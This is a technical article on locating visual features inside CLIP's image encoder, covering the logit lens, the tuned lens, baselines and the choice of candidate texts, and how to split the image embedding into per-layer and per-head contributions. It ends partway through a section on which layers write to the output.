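# Locating visual features inside CLIP with the logit lens and related methods

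## CLIP's image encoder, the logit lens and the question they raise

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into vectors of the same length, so that a photograph's vector is close to those of the sentences that describe it. OpenAI published it in 2021, and researchers have since built its image encoder into systems that classify, segment and generate pictures. Given a photograph of a dog on a beach, the encoder returns a vector of several hundred numbers. Together these numbers represent both the dog and the beach, but none of them is labelled, and the vector doesn't show how the encoder produced them.

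The logit lens is probably the simplest of several tools for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers use it to apply a model's final output step to a state from the middle of the model and look at the result. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020. In June 2024, Gytis Daujotas suggested using lenses of this kind on CLIP to find out why a visual feature shows up in an image, and perhaps to edit the image better. This sounds like a search for the feature's location, but "where is the dog?" has at least four meanings inside a network like CLIP.

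### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Learning became another four times more efficient when they trained the network only to match images with their captions, instead of predicting words.

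This matching task is the "contrastive" part of the name. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768). The image encoder turns every image into a vector v, the text encoder turns every caption into a vector t, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false pairs. The formula divides out the vectors' lengths, so only direction matters, and every text defines a direction in the shared vector space, usually called the joint space. We can then estimate how much dog is in an image by measuring how far its vector points along the direction of *dog*.

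Classification then needs no further training. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and horses, a user writes one sentence for each class ("A photo of a dog." and so on), encodes the sentences, and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled examples. The text vectors play the same role as the fixed table of weights in an ordinary classifier, as Radford and colleagues point out, so the user creates CLIP's output layer by writing the sentences.

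That makes it harder to search for a feature by name. The word "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" can mean a breed of dog or an athlete. Putting the label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, which suggests how much wording can matter. A search for "the dog feature" that starts from a text vector will find whatever matches CLIP's encoding of that particular text.

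### One photograph through the encoder

CLIP's image encoder comes in two designs, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The lens suits the vision transformer because its internal states keep the same width throughout. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which adapts the transformer from language processing to take squares of an image instead of words.

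In the version called ViT-L/14, the photograph of the dog on the beach enters at 224 by 224 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 256 patches in a 16 by 16 grid. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The encoder also appends a class token to the sequence, a vector that corresponds to no part of the picture and starts out identical for every image. The class token gathers information from the patches as the computation proceeds.

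All 257 vectors now go through 24 layers, each with two steps:

z′ = z + attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies learned factors. The attention step has 16 heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights, summing to 1, over all the tokens. It then takes the weighted sum of the tokens' vectors and multiplies it by the head's own matrix. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Its hidden units are the model's neurons.

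So attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, and the dog's pixels can affect the class token only through it. From the first layer on, a patch can draw on any other patch, however far away, whereas a convolutional network has to pass information outwards layer by layer.

After the last layer, the encoder keeps the class token and discards the 256 patch tokens. It normalises the class token once more and multiplies it by a learned matrix P. The resulting 768 numbers are the image embedding, the vector v that CLIP compares with texts.

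Note the plus signs in the two steps above. No layer replaces a token's vector; each adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and describe layers as reading from it and writing to it, where "writing" just means adding a vector. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They worked this out for small language models, but the vision transformer has the same additive structure. Writing aₖ for what the attention step of layer k adds to the class token, mₖ for what the MLP adds, and z₀ for the starting vector, the whole encoder comes down to

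v = P · LN(z₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₂₄ + m₂₄)

Most of the methods for locating a feature in CLIP exploit this sum in one way or another.

### The logit lens

GPT-2, the language model nostalgebraist studied, has the same kind of sum. Its largest version uses a matrix W to turn each word or word fragment into a vector of 1,600 numbers, modifies that vector in 48 layers, and multiplies the result by the transpose of W. This produces one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next word. In the post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist observed that the last multiplication can be done early. One can multiply the vector after layer 12 or layer 33 by the transpose of W and see which words score highest.

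The words made sense surprisingly often. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, and the next layers gave shallow guesses of the right grammatical type. By the middle of the network the guesses were fairly good, and later layers refined them. In one test, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an intermediate layer continued "an aut" with "oreceptor", but the model's final prediction was the correct "oregressive". After "175", the top prediction was "million" in early layers and a comma at the end, while the correct answer was "billion".

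The logit lens would not work on every network. A network could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the output matrix could no longer decode the intermediate vectors. Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 is not like that. Each layer adds to a running sum, which makes it easy to learn to change nothing, so vectors tend to keep their coordinates from layer to layer. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. This explanation is plausible, but nostalgebraist admitted being puzzled by something it leaves out. The input word disappears from the lens's readout almost at once, when one would have expected a gradual shift from input to output.

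A formula makes the assumption behind the lens easier to see. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as running the model with every remaining layer's addition set to zero. Carried over to CLIP's class token after layer k, that gives

readout after layer k = P · LN(z₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + aₖ + mₖ)

Replacing the later layers' contribution with zero is somewhat arbitrary. If those layers always add roughly the same large vector, the model may depend on it as a constant, and leaving it out distorts the readout. Belrose and colleagues found many cases where the lens fails. On one GPT-Neo model it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input word. The additive structure therefore makes a logit lens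 possible but doesn't guarantee that it works on a given model.

The logit lens requires even more caution with CLIP than with GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, and it makes a prediction at every position in the text. CLIP's training applies P only to the class token, so reading out a patch token applies P to a kind of vector it was never trained on. Before the first layer, the class token holds no information about the image, so its readout there is the same for every image. CLIP also has no output vocabulary. The readout is a vector in the joint space, and to interpret it, one has to supply candidate texts and see which is closest, so the lens can't identify a dog unless "dog" is among them.

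Researchers have nonetheless applied the logit lens to vision models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, applies an image classifier's output layer to the class token after each layer and records the layer at which the correct class first ranks highest. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that CLIP's classifier head can serve as a logit lens.

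### Daujotas's proposal

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), Gytis Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and a feature fires on an image when its activation there is above zero. The features have no names in advance, so a person or another model has to examine the images on which each one fires and infer what it likely represents.

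His dictionary held 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 fired on at least one image. Some corresponded to golden retrievers, others to a count of two, times of day or the border of the image. He could also alter a picture by changing features in its embedding and feeding the result to an image generator.

Daujotas proposed using logit lens approaches on CLIP in one sentence of the post's list of future work. He thought they might "localize" the reason a feature fires, and that this could in turn point to better edits, such as removing or changing something in the picture. A footnote points to ViT-Prisma, a code library by Sonia Joseph. The post contains no logit lens experiments.

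The sentence contains one claim about diagnosis and another about editing, and the diagnosis could succeed without helping the edit. Daujotas edited the final embedding directly, without needing to know where in the encoder a feature came from. "Localize" is also vague. A commenter on the post wanted to know which pixels are causally responsible for activating a feature, but applying a lens layer by layer does not show this.

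### Four meanings of "where"

This example returns to the photograph of the dog on the beach and assumes that CLIP ranks "A photo of a dog." above the other candidate texts. It uses invented layer numbers to illustrate real distinctions.

Suppose readouts of the class token rank "dog" first from layer 21 onwards. This shows only that the information has reached that token by layer 21 in a form P can pick up. A small classifier trained on the patch tokens might detect the dog at layer 10. The layer at which an object becomes readable also varies between objects. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the logit lens to the image tokens inside a vision-language model, a language model that accepts pictures. Tokens on a plate gave nothing useful until the middle layers, and then gave "plate", "white" and "round", while "hat" and "bowl" ranked first for their objects from the earliest layers.

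We may instead want to know which component writes the dog into the embedding. The sum helps here because each term has a direct contribution, which is what that layer or head adds to the final embedding without passing through any later layer. The terms are not strictly independent, because the final normalisation divides by the spread of the whole sum. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) handles this by rewriting the normalisation as a scaling and a shift, with the mean and spread taken from the image at hand. It finds that most of the direct contribution in CLIP comes from the last four attention layers. Suppose that in our photograph a head in layer 21 writes most of the dog.

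That head may be only the courier. Some earlier layer had to combine fur, ears and snout into a dog before the head could pass it on, and what such a layer does for the output is an indirect effect: influence that reaches the embedding through the later layers that read its work. The difference matters in practice. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed what neurons write as it travels through later attention heads to the output. In a 12-layer CLIP model the neurons that mattered most by this route were in layers 8 to 10, although the direct contributions of MLP layers are close to constant from image to image. A list of direct contributions would pass over them. (The 2024 paper uses "indirect effect" more broadly, for the whole change in the output when one intervenes on a neuron.)

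A third question is which patches supply the information about the dog. The head in layer 21 forms a weighted sum over the tokens, so one can split its output into each patch's contribution and draw these contributions as a map over the photograph. The map shows which tokens the head took information from, but that information may have come from pixels elsewhere in the image, because every patch token has already been through 20 layers of attention across the entire image. For example, the token for a patch of sand next to the dog may contain a lot of information about the dog, and if the head draws on that token, the map highlights the sand.

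Finally, finding the site where the model uses the feature requires changing the state there and checking whether the output changes. If the dog-writing head is removed and "dog" still wins by nearly the same margin, because other heads also supply it or later layers make up the loss, then the answer did not depend on that head, even though the head wrote the dog. Similarly, if the trained classifier finds the dog in a patch token at layer 10 but no later head draws on that token, the dog is readable there but has no effect on the output.

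A model can also hold information that the lens doesn't show. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 correctly repeated the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text, yet the lens showed it only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the word in some form all along to copy it. *PatchLens* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models in general: later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest midway, and information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking.

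What counts as "use" also depends on the labels CLIP is choosing between. A component that determines whether CLIP labels an image "dog" or "cat" may have no effect on whether it labels the scene "beach" or "desert".

Given these four meanings, the task in Daujotas's sentence requires more than the logit lens it names. A logit lens finds where a feature is readable. Identifying what causes the feature to fire requires the indirect effects and the interventions, and editing the photograph itself requires knowing which pixels to change.

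## Reading intermediate layers against text

A lens readout of CLIP needs one pass of the image through the encoder and no training. One saves the class token after every layer, applies the final layer normalisation and the matrix P to each saved vector, and compares the result with the embeddings of some texts. With zₖ for the class token after layer k and t for a text embedding, this is

rₖ = P · LN(zₖ)

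sₖ(t) = cos(rₖ, t)

After the last layer, rₖ is the image embedding and the scores are CLIP's ordinary zero-shot scores, which makes a convenient check on the code. Radford and colleagues turn such scores into probabilities by multiplying them by a temperature parameter τ and applying a softmax. The same step works at any layer:

pₖ(t) = exp(τ · sₖ(t)) / Σ exp(τ · sₖ(t′))

The sum runs over all the texts t′ on the user's list.

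The dot product of t with P · LN(zₖ) equals the dot product of Pᵀt with LN(zₖ). Each text therefore defines the same direction in the residual stream at every layer, and the lens measures how far the normalised class token extends along it. In ViT-L/14, P maps 1,024 numbers to 768, so at least 256 independent directions of the normalised class token have no effect on the score for any text. An early layer can store information in these directions for later layers to use, and the lens will not detect it.

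Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so a score reflects how large a share of the class token points towards "dog", not the absolute amount.

### A worked example

The table gives invented scores for the photograph of the dog on the beach against four sentences of the form "A photo of a dog," at five layers of a 24-layer encoder. The number in brackets is the score minus the same sentence's average score at that layer over a few thousand unrelated photographs.

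| After layer | dog | cat | beach | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.020 (0.000) | 0.024 (0.000) | 0.031 (+0.001) | 0.035 (−0.001) |
| 12 | 0.050 (+0.009) | 0.052 (+0.005) | 0.058 (+0.003) | 0.063 (−0.001) |
| 18 | 0.118 (+0.028) | 0.112 (+0.018) | 0.121 (+0.029) | 0.110 (+0.007) |
| 21 | 0.205 (+0.075) | 0.160 (+0.032) | 0.190 (+0.072) | 0.125 (+0.005) |
| 24 | 0.262 (+0.102) | 0.185 (+0.030) | 0.241 (+0.091) | 0.140 (−0.008) |

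On the raw scores, "car" ranks first after layers 6 and 12, "beach" after layer 18, and "dog" from layer 21 on. In this example, "car" scores high at layers 6 and 12 on nearly every image, and the bracketed numbers show that this photograph scores slightly below average on it. Its early lead is therefore not evidence that CLIP first takes the photograph for a car. On the bracketed numbers, "dog" already ranks first at layer 12, but the margin (0.009 against 0.005) is too small to trust without knowing how much the scores vary from image to image.

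Converting the scores to probabilities hides how little they differ. With τ = 100, the softmax gives "car" a probability of 45% after layer 12, even though all four scores lie within 0.013 of one another.

### Choosing the texts

Deleting "beach" from the list makes "dog" come first from layer 18 instead of layer 21 and raises its probability after the last layer from 89% to over 99.9%, even though the encoder hasn't changed. A statement like "the dog becomes readable at layer 18" is therefore incomplete without the list of texts.

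In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) treat the existing lenses as instances of one procedure, which scores the internal state against a set of reference vectors, each paired with a description, and returns the descriptions with the highest scores. In a language model, the embedding or output matrix supplies both the descriptions and the vectors. In CLIP, the user supplies the descriptions and the text encoder computes the vectors.

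A long list, such as the thousand ImageNet class names or a large set of captions, can turn up things the user didn't think of, but it also tends to contain near-synonyms. If "dog", "puppy" and "golden retriever" are all on the list, they will swap places from layer to layer, and their order means little. For a specific question, a short list of true alternatives is usually better. To find out when the class token separates dogs from cats, one can follow the difference sₖ(dog) − sₖ(cat), which largely cancels whatever the two sentences have in common.

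*Encoded but Unused* turns this idea into a score for vision-language models. To test whether an image token contains evidence for "yellow", it computes the fraction of other colours that rank below "yellow" in the lens readout. A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers. Together with a similar test for the object itself, the method reached ROC-AUC values of 0.95 and 0.91 on two models (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). It did better than a method that uses only the word's own probability. The experiment used a language model's vocabulary, but the reason for comparing a word with its alternatives applies at least as much to CLIP, where the probabilities depend entirely on the user's list.

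### Choosing a baseline

CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space. Researchers call this the modality gap, and Krojer and colleagues credit Liang and colleagues (2022) with describing it. Training only requires a matching image and caption to score higher than mismatched ones, not to have the same embedding, so a cosine similarity of 0.26 can be an excellent match.

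For the lens, the trouble is that some texts lie closer than others to the region where the images are. Let mₖ be the average of the readouts rₖ over many images, and write rₖ = mₖ + dₖ, where dₖ is what distinguishes this image. Then

t · rₖ = t · mₖ + t · dₖ

The first term is the same for every photograph but varies by text and layer. It is why "car" ranked first in the table. Subtracting each text's average score across images at the same layer removes most of it. Before the first layer, the corrected scores should be exactly zero because the class token is still identical for every image.

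The result depends on which images are averaged to make the baseline. Subtracting the average of a collection of pet photographs removes most of the information about a dog along with the bias.

Belrose and colleagues measured the equivalent bias in language models. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias that large, the readout drifts in a predictable direction with depth, whatever the input, and the drift is easy to mistake for the model converging on a prediction.

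*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to image tokens in late layers of a vision-language model and mostly got commas, articles and prepositions. Removing a direction common to text in general changed the output for the same tokens to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples, and the direction came from text rather than from an average over images, so they only illustrate that a shared component can hide a readable one.

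### Rank and first place

Many studies report the layer at which the correct answer first ranks highest. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* does this for an image classifier, but only for images whose correct class ranks first at some layer. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes images the model gets wrong at every layer, so the average can look early. A class can also rank first at one layer and drop at a later one. Belrose and colleagues use a stricter measure, the layer after which the top answer no longer changes.

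The full ranking can show support for a class that isn't in first place. In the table, "dog" is second after layer 18, 0.003 behind "beach", which would count as a miss if we looked only at first places. However, a class that climbs from 900th to 40th out of a thousand has gained a lot of support but still would not be CLIP's answer.

A label's final rank can also affect how early it seems to settle. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applied the lens to the class token of an image classifier and recorded the layer at which each position in the final ranking became fixed. The positions tended to settle in order from first to third, and this tendency was moderate but statistically significant. If CLIP behaves the same way, "dog" will seem to settle earlier than "beach" in our photograph because it ranks first, which would not show that the encoder computes dogs in earlier layers than beaches.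 A fair comparison needs some images where "dog" ranks first and others where "beach" does.

### The lens on classification transformers

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, carried out the most thorough study of this kind on vision transformers. Their models were classifiers, not CLIP. A classifier ends with a learned matrix E that has one row for each class, and they multiplied E by the tokens after every layer, image tokens as well as the class token. From the resulting ranking they computed an identifiability score:

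identifiability = 1 − (position of the correct class) / (number of classes)

Positions start at 0, so the score is 1 if the correct class ranks first and close to 0 if it ranks last. With a thousand classes, even a score of 0.95 means that fifty other classes rank above the correct one. They therefore also reported a stricter measure, the identifiability rate, which is the percentage of tokens with a score of exactly 1.

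They tested seven models on five images from every class of ImageNet-S, a selection of ImageNet images with the objects outlined. The average score rose with depth in all seven, for both the class token and the image tokens, and varied more among the image tokens. These are the identifiability rates of the image tokens after the last layer:

| Model | What sets it apart | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, patches of 32 by 32 pixels | 60.73% |
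| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 67.04% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 layers | 72.58% |
| MIIL | better labels in pre-training | 78.52% |
| CIFAR100 | fine-tuned on a set of 100 classes | 90.35% |
| Refinement | extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% |
| GAP | classifies from the average of the tokens, without a class token | 52.09% |

These rates are surprisingly high, given that training applied E only to the class token in most of these models. The GAP model has the lowest rate, even though it classifies from the average of its image tokens, which might seem to make each token easier to read than in the other models. Vilas and colleagues suspect that it spreads information about the class over many components. The CIFAR100 figure isn't comparable with the rest, because picking the right class is easier when there are only a hundred.

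In every model, the number of images with at least one image token for which the correct class ranked first was higher than the number of images the model classified correctly. Some misclassified images therefore also had such a token.

Vilas and colleagues then set the attention weights between different image tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero, and the rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give. Cutting the attention between the image tokens and the class token left the rate unchanged. So the image tokens build their class information by exchanging information with one another, not by getting it from the class token. I would not read more into the size of the drop, because the network was never trained without exchange between patches.

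By the deeper layers, many background tokens also gave the class, though tokens on the object gave it earlier and more often. When Vilas and colleagues deleted the object's tokens from the input, the rate among the background tokens dropped from 56.24% to 38.68%, still far above chance. The row of E for a class evidently includes the surroundings in which the class tends to appear. CLIP learned from captioned photographs, so its text directions probably include surroundings too, and a rising "dog" score may partly come from a lead or a lawn.

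### What carries over to CLIP

If the rows of a matrix T are the text embeddings, T · P can replace E when computing identifiability scores for CLIP's class token.

The percentages don't carry over to CLIP, because the rows of E were trained on exactly those classes, while CLIP's rows come from a separate text encoder and change with the wording. Vilas and colleagues studied only classifiers and left models with other kinds of output to future work. The rise with depth seems more likely to carry over, since CLIP's encoder has the same additive structure. *Capsule Lens* (2026) also provides some evidence that doesn't depend on text. It measured how cleanly visual concepts separate from one another at each layer, in components of CLIP and of two vision-language models. In several of the encoders, the separation increased sharply towards the final layers.

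There is less direct evidence on CLIP than the literature suggests. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* credits a 2024 post by Sonia Joseph and Neel Nanda with showing a logit lens on CLIP. But Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the post used a transformer trained on ImageNet classes, not CLIP's. If they are right, the post, like Vilas and colleagues' results, is a reason to expect the lens to work on CLIP, but not direct evidence that it does.

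### When the information is there but the lens misses it

Suppose "dog" scores no better than the baseline until layer 18. Before then, the class token may contain no information about the dog, or it may contain information that lies in directions P discards or that later layers have yet to move into the direction for "dog".

Belrose and colleagues documented this second possibility in language models and called it representational drift. They compared the covariance matrices of the internal states at different layers, which show how much directions vary and which ones vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the last layer often differed abruptly from those before it. A few directions with enormous variance added to the problem. In the largest Pythia model, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate all later layers.

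Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer its own correction before the final steps. Written for CLIP's class token, it would be

rₖ = P · LN(Aₖ zₖ + bₖ)

The vector bₖ approximates what the remaining layers add on average, which the plain lens treats as zero. The matrix Aₖ converts the coordinates of layer k into those of the last layer. Aₖ starts as the identity matrix and bₖ as zero, so neither has any effect at first. Training then adjusts both so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, while the model stays frozen. Because the target is the model's own output, including its mistakes, rather than the correct answer, training does not reward the lens for extracting information that the model contains but doesn't use, as it would an ordinary classifier.

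On the language models tested, the tuned lens predicted the text better than the logit lens at every layer and had much less bias. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, with a modest loss, which is consistent with a gradual drift across layers. Training a full set of corrections took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

### What a learned map can add

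A map trained to predict the output, such as the tuned lens, can return a concept before the model has computed it. Suppose that after layer 8 the class token contains "sandy texture" and "blue at the top", and that the encoder only combines them into "beach" at layer 17. If these two features usually accompany a final output of "beach" in the training photographs, the tuned lens learns to return "beach" at layer 8. This correctly predicts the output but places the formation of the beach feature nine layers too early.

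*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also objects that the tuned lens's learned maps may hide intermediate steps and return something close to the final output. It cites evidence from language models that the tuned lens skips over these steps more than the logit lens does.

Belrose and colleagues checked whether their lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model's internal state and let the model finish its computation. They removed each direction by mean-ablation, which sets the state's value along the direction to its average. At layer 18 of a Pythia model, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens but only weakly affected the model.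 This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on irrelevant information, but it doesn't settle the beach case. Erasing "sandy texture" would change both the lens's output and CLIP's, so the lens would pass the test while still placing the beach at too early a layer.

Classifiers trained on correct labels carry a greater risk of detecting information that the model doesn't use. Vilas and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32. In some inner layers, these classifiers predicted the class more accurately than the projection through E. But when the researchers deleted image tokens in order of the classifiers' scores, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

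Nobody seems to have published a tuned lens for CLIP's image encoder. Belrose and colleagues worked only with language models, though they thought the approach would probably extend to other kinds of data. For ViT-L/14, each Aₖ would hold about a million numbers, so training it would be a small job. The designer would have to pick a training target, because CLIP has no fixed vocabulary for matching probabilities. Matching the final image embedding directly would avoid tying the lens to one list of texts.

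The closest existing experiment, *TOAST* (2024), aimed to make models smaller. It replaced single blocks of OpenCLIP ViT-B, an open reproduction of CLIP, with a linear map fitted on 3,000 training samples, and let the rest of the encoder run as usual. Going by the reported changes, the intact model classifies about 70% of ImageNet correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.35% when the map replaced the step from block 2 to block 3, and to 57.93% when it replaced the step from block 0 to block 1. Later blocks were harder to replace. So a linear map can imitate some single steps of CLIP's encoder fairly well. A tuned lens at an early layer would have to approximate all the remaining layers at once, including the ones that were harder to replace, and I know of no result that shows how much of the final embedding it would recover.

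### Lenses inside language models

Much of the recent work on lenses and images studies vision-language models such as LLaVA rather than CLIP alone. LLaVA runs an image through CLIP's encoder, converts the patch tokens with a small adapter network, and feeds them to a language model as if they were words. Because the language model has a vocabulary, the original logit lens works on these image tokens without a list of texts to compare them with.

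Neo and colleagues read the intermediate layers of LLaVA 1.5 against text. The image tokens became easier to read as words from layer to layer, although nobody had trained the model to do this. To test where the object information sits, they used 4,318 photographs that each contained one small object of the chosen kind. They replaced selected image tokens with an average token before the language model received them, and counted how often it stopped mentioning an object it had previously described. This happened in 71.79% of cases when they replaced the tokens on the object and their immediate neighbours (about 33 of 576 tokens), in 48.72% when they replaced 40 tokens chosen by a standard gradient-based method, and in 2.44% when they replaced 40 random tokens.

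The logit lens works less well in other models. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) report that its maps are often poor in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to the mixing of image and text information inside the language model. This explanation is incomplete, because these models process tokens from left to right, so an image token that comes before the question can't receive any information from it.

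Krojer and colleagues argue that the lens is largely at fault. Their alternative, LatentLens, compares an image token with words in context instead of with the bare vocabulary. They ran 2.99 million image captions through the language model and stored its internal vectors for the words at eight layers. They then looked up the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a given image token. For a patch on a church tower, a match might be "clocks", from the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

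The LatentLens paper tested its method on 15 vision-language models. Nine were controlled models that paired three language models with three image encoders, training an adapter between them and keeping both frozen. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five top-ranked words for an image token fitted the image, and it agreed substantially with human annotators on 1,020 test cases. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, against 24% with the logit lens and 32% with a comparison to the input embeddings. In the early layers of the nine controlled models, the logit lens stayed below 25%. A tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens.

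One of their examples suggests why. On a picture of written text, LatentLens returned "couch" for an image token where the logit lens returned "potato". A language model's output layer predicts the next word, so the logit lens can return a word that would follow the token's content. CLIP's output represents the image, so the logit lens doesn't have this particular problem in CLIP.

The 68% doesn't measure whether a token describes its own patch, because the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Two of the larger models reached only 33% to 35%. For one of these, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* built a lens from the weights of the model's text-reading attention heads, and this lens scored 40.5 points higher. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words they found affect what the model writes.

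None of these lenses can locate a feature inside CLIP. Layer 0 of the language model comes after CLIP's encoder and the adapter, so a dog feature that is readable there could have formed at any layer of the encoder. The adapter can also create the match with words by itself. DINOv2, one of the three image encoders in the LatentLens experiments, was trained on images without any text, and its tokens were also consistently interpretable. Applying LatentLens inside CLIP would not be straightforward, because CLIP's training aligns images with texts only at the final embeddings, and there is no reason to expect the intermediate layers of its two encoders to match.

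## Attributing the reading to layers, heads and neurons

When a lens readout first ranks "dog" highest after layer 21, the ranking doesn't show which layers produced it. Layer 21 may have added most of the "dog" score, or only a small final amount on top of what earlier layers added. It may also have left the "dog" score unchanged and lowered the score of "beach". The class token is a sum, so one can distinguish these cases by computing how much each term adds to the final score.

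In their 2023 paper on CLIP's vision transformers, Gandelsman and colleagues split the image embedding into one vector per layer, then per head, and finally per head and source token. All of these vectors lie in the joint image-text space, so one can compare each with texts.

### Splitting the embedding

If the last step were only the matrix P, the split would be trivial, because P · (a + b) = P · a + P · b. But the final layer normalisation comes before P, and it is not linear. With x for the final class token, it is

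LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 1,024 numbers in x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Only μ and σ make the formula non-linear. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the encoder, note the two values, and from then on treat them as constants for that image. The direct contribution of the attention step of layer k is then

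c(aₖ) = P · (γ ⊙ aₖ) / σ

and the same formula works for the MLPs and the starting vector. Together with a leftover constant, P · (β − γμ/σ), these contributions add up exactly to the embedding v. The 2023 paper splits the constant equally among the attention terms. Since every head gets the same share, this doesn't change which heads rank highest for a given text.

The score for "dog" splits in the same way. The dot product t · v is the sum of the dot products of t with each contribution. Dividing each of these dot products by the lengths of t and v gives that component's share of the cosine similarity. A negative share means that the component pushes the embedding away from "dog".

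An attention step is itself a sum over heads h and source tokens i:

aₖ = Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢ · Wₕ · LN(zᵢ)

αₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to token i when it updates the class token, and Wₕ is the head's own matrix. In ViT-L/14, this gives 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 attention terms for a single photograph. Adding up a head's terms over all tokens gives the head's contribution. Adding up a patch's terms over all heads gives the patch's contribution, which the same paper uses to segment images.

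### Why a contribution differs from a change in the readout

Subtracting the lens readout after layer 20 from the readout after layer 21 does not give layer 21's contribution, because the lens normalises each intermediate state by that state's own spread, whereas all the contributions are normalised by the spread of the final state.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the class token has 6 units along the direction for "dog" after layer 20 and a spread of 20, so the lens reading for "dog" is 6/20 = 0.30. Layer 21 adds a lot of information about the beach but nothing along the "dog" direction. The spread rises to 24, and the reading drops to 6/24 = 0.25. Layer 22 adds 2 units of "dog" while the spread rises to 32, so the reading stays at 8/32 = 0.25. If the final spread is 40, layer 21 directly contributes 0 to "dog" and layer 22 contributes 2/40 = 0.05.

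Both methods account for the whole final score but divide it among the layers differently. The changes in the readout add up to the final readout minus the one before the first layer, while the contributions add up to the final readout itself. The contributions are better for finding which layer wrote the dog feature, and the lens readings are better for finding what was readable partway through the model.

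Holding σ fixed is still a convention for splitting the embedding into contributions. If layer 21 stopped adding its beach component, σ would shrink, and the rest of the embedding, including the dog component, would be scaled up. The later layers would also receive a different input and might produce a different output.

### Which layers write to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which contributions matter by mean-ablating them (replacing each with its average over the ImageNet validation set) and measuring the drop in zero-shot accuracy. They made the replacement in the final sum, after all the layers had run, so the test measures only direct contributions.

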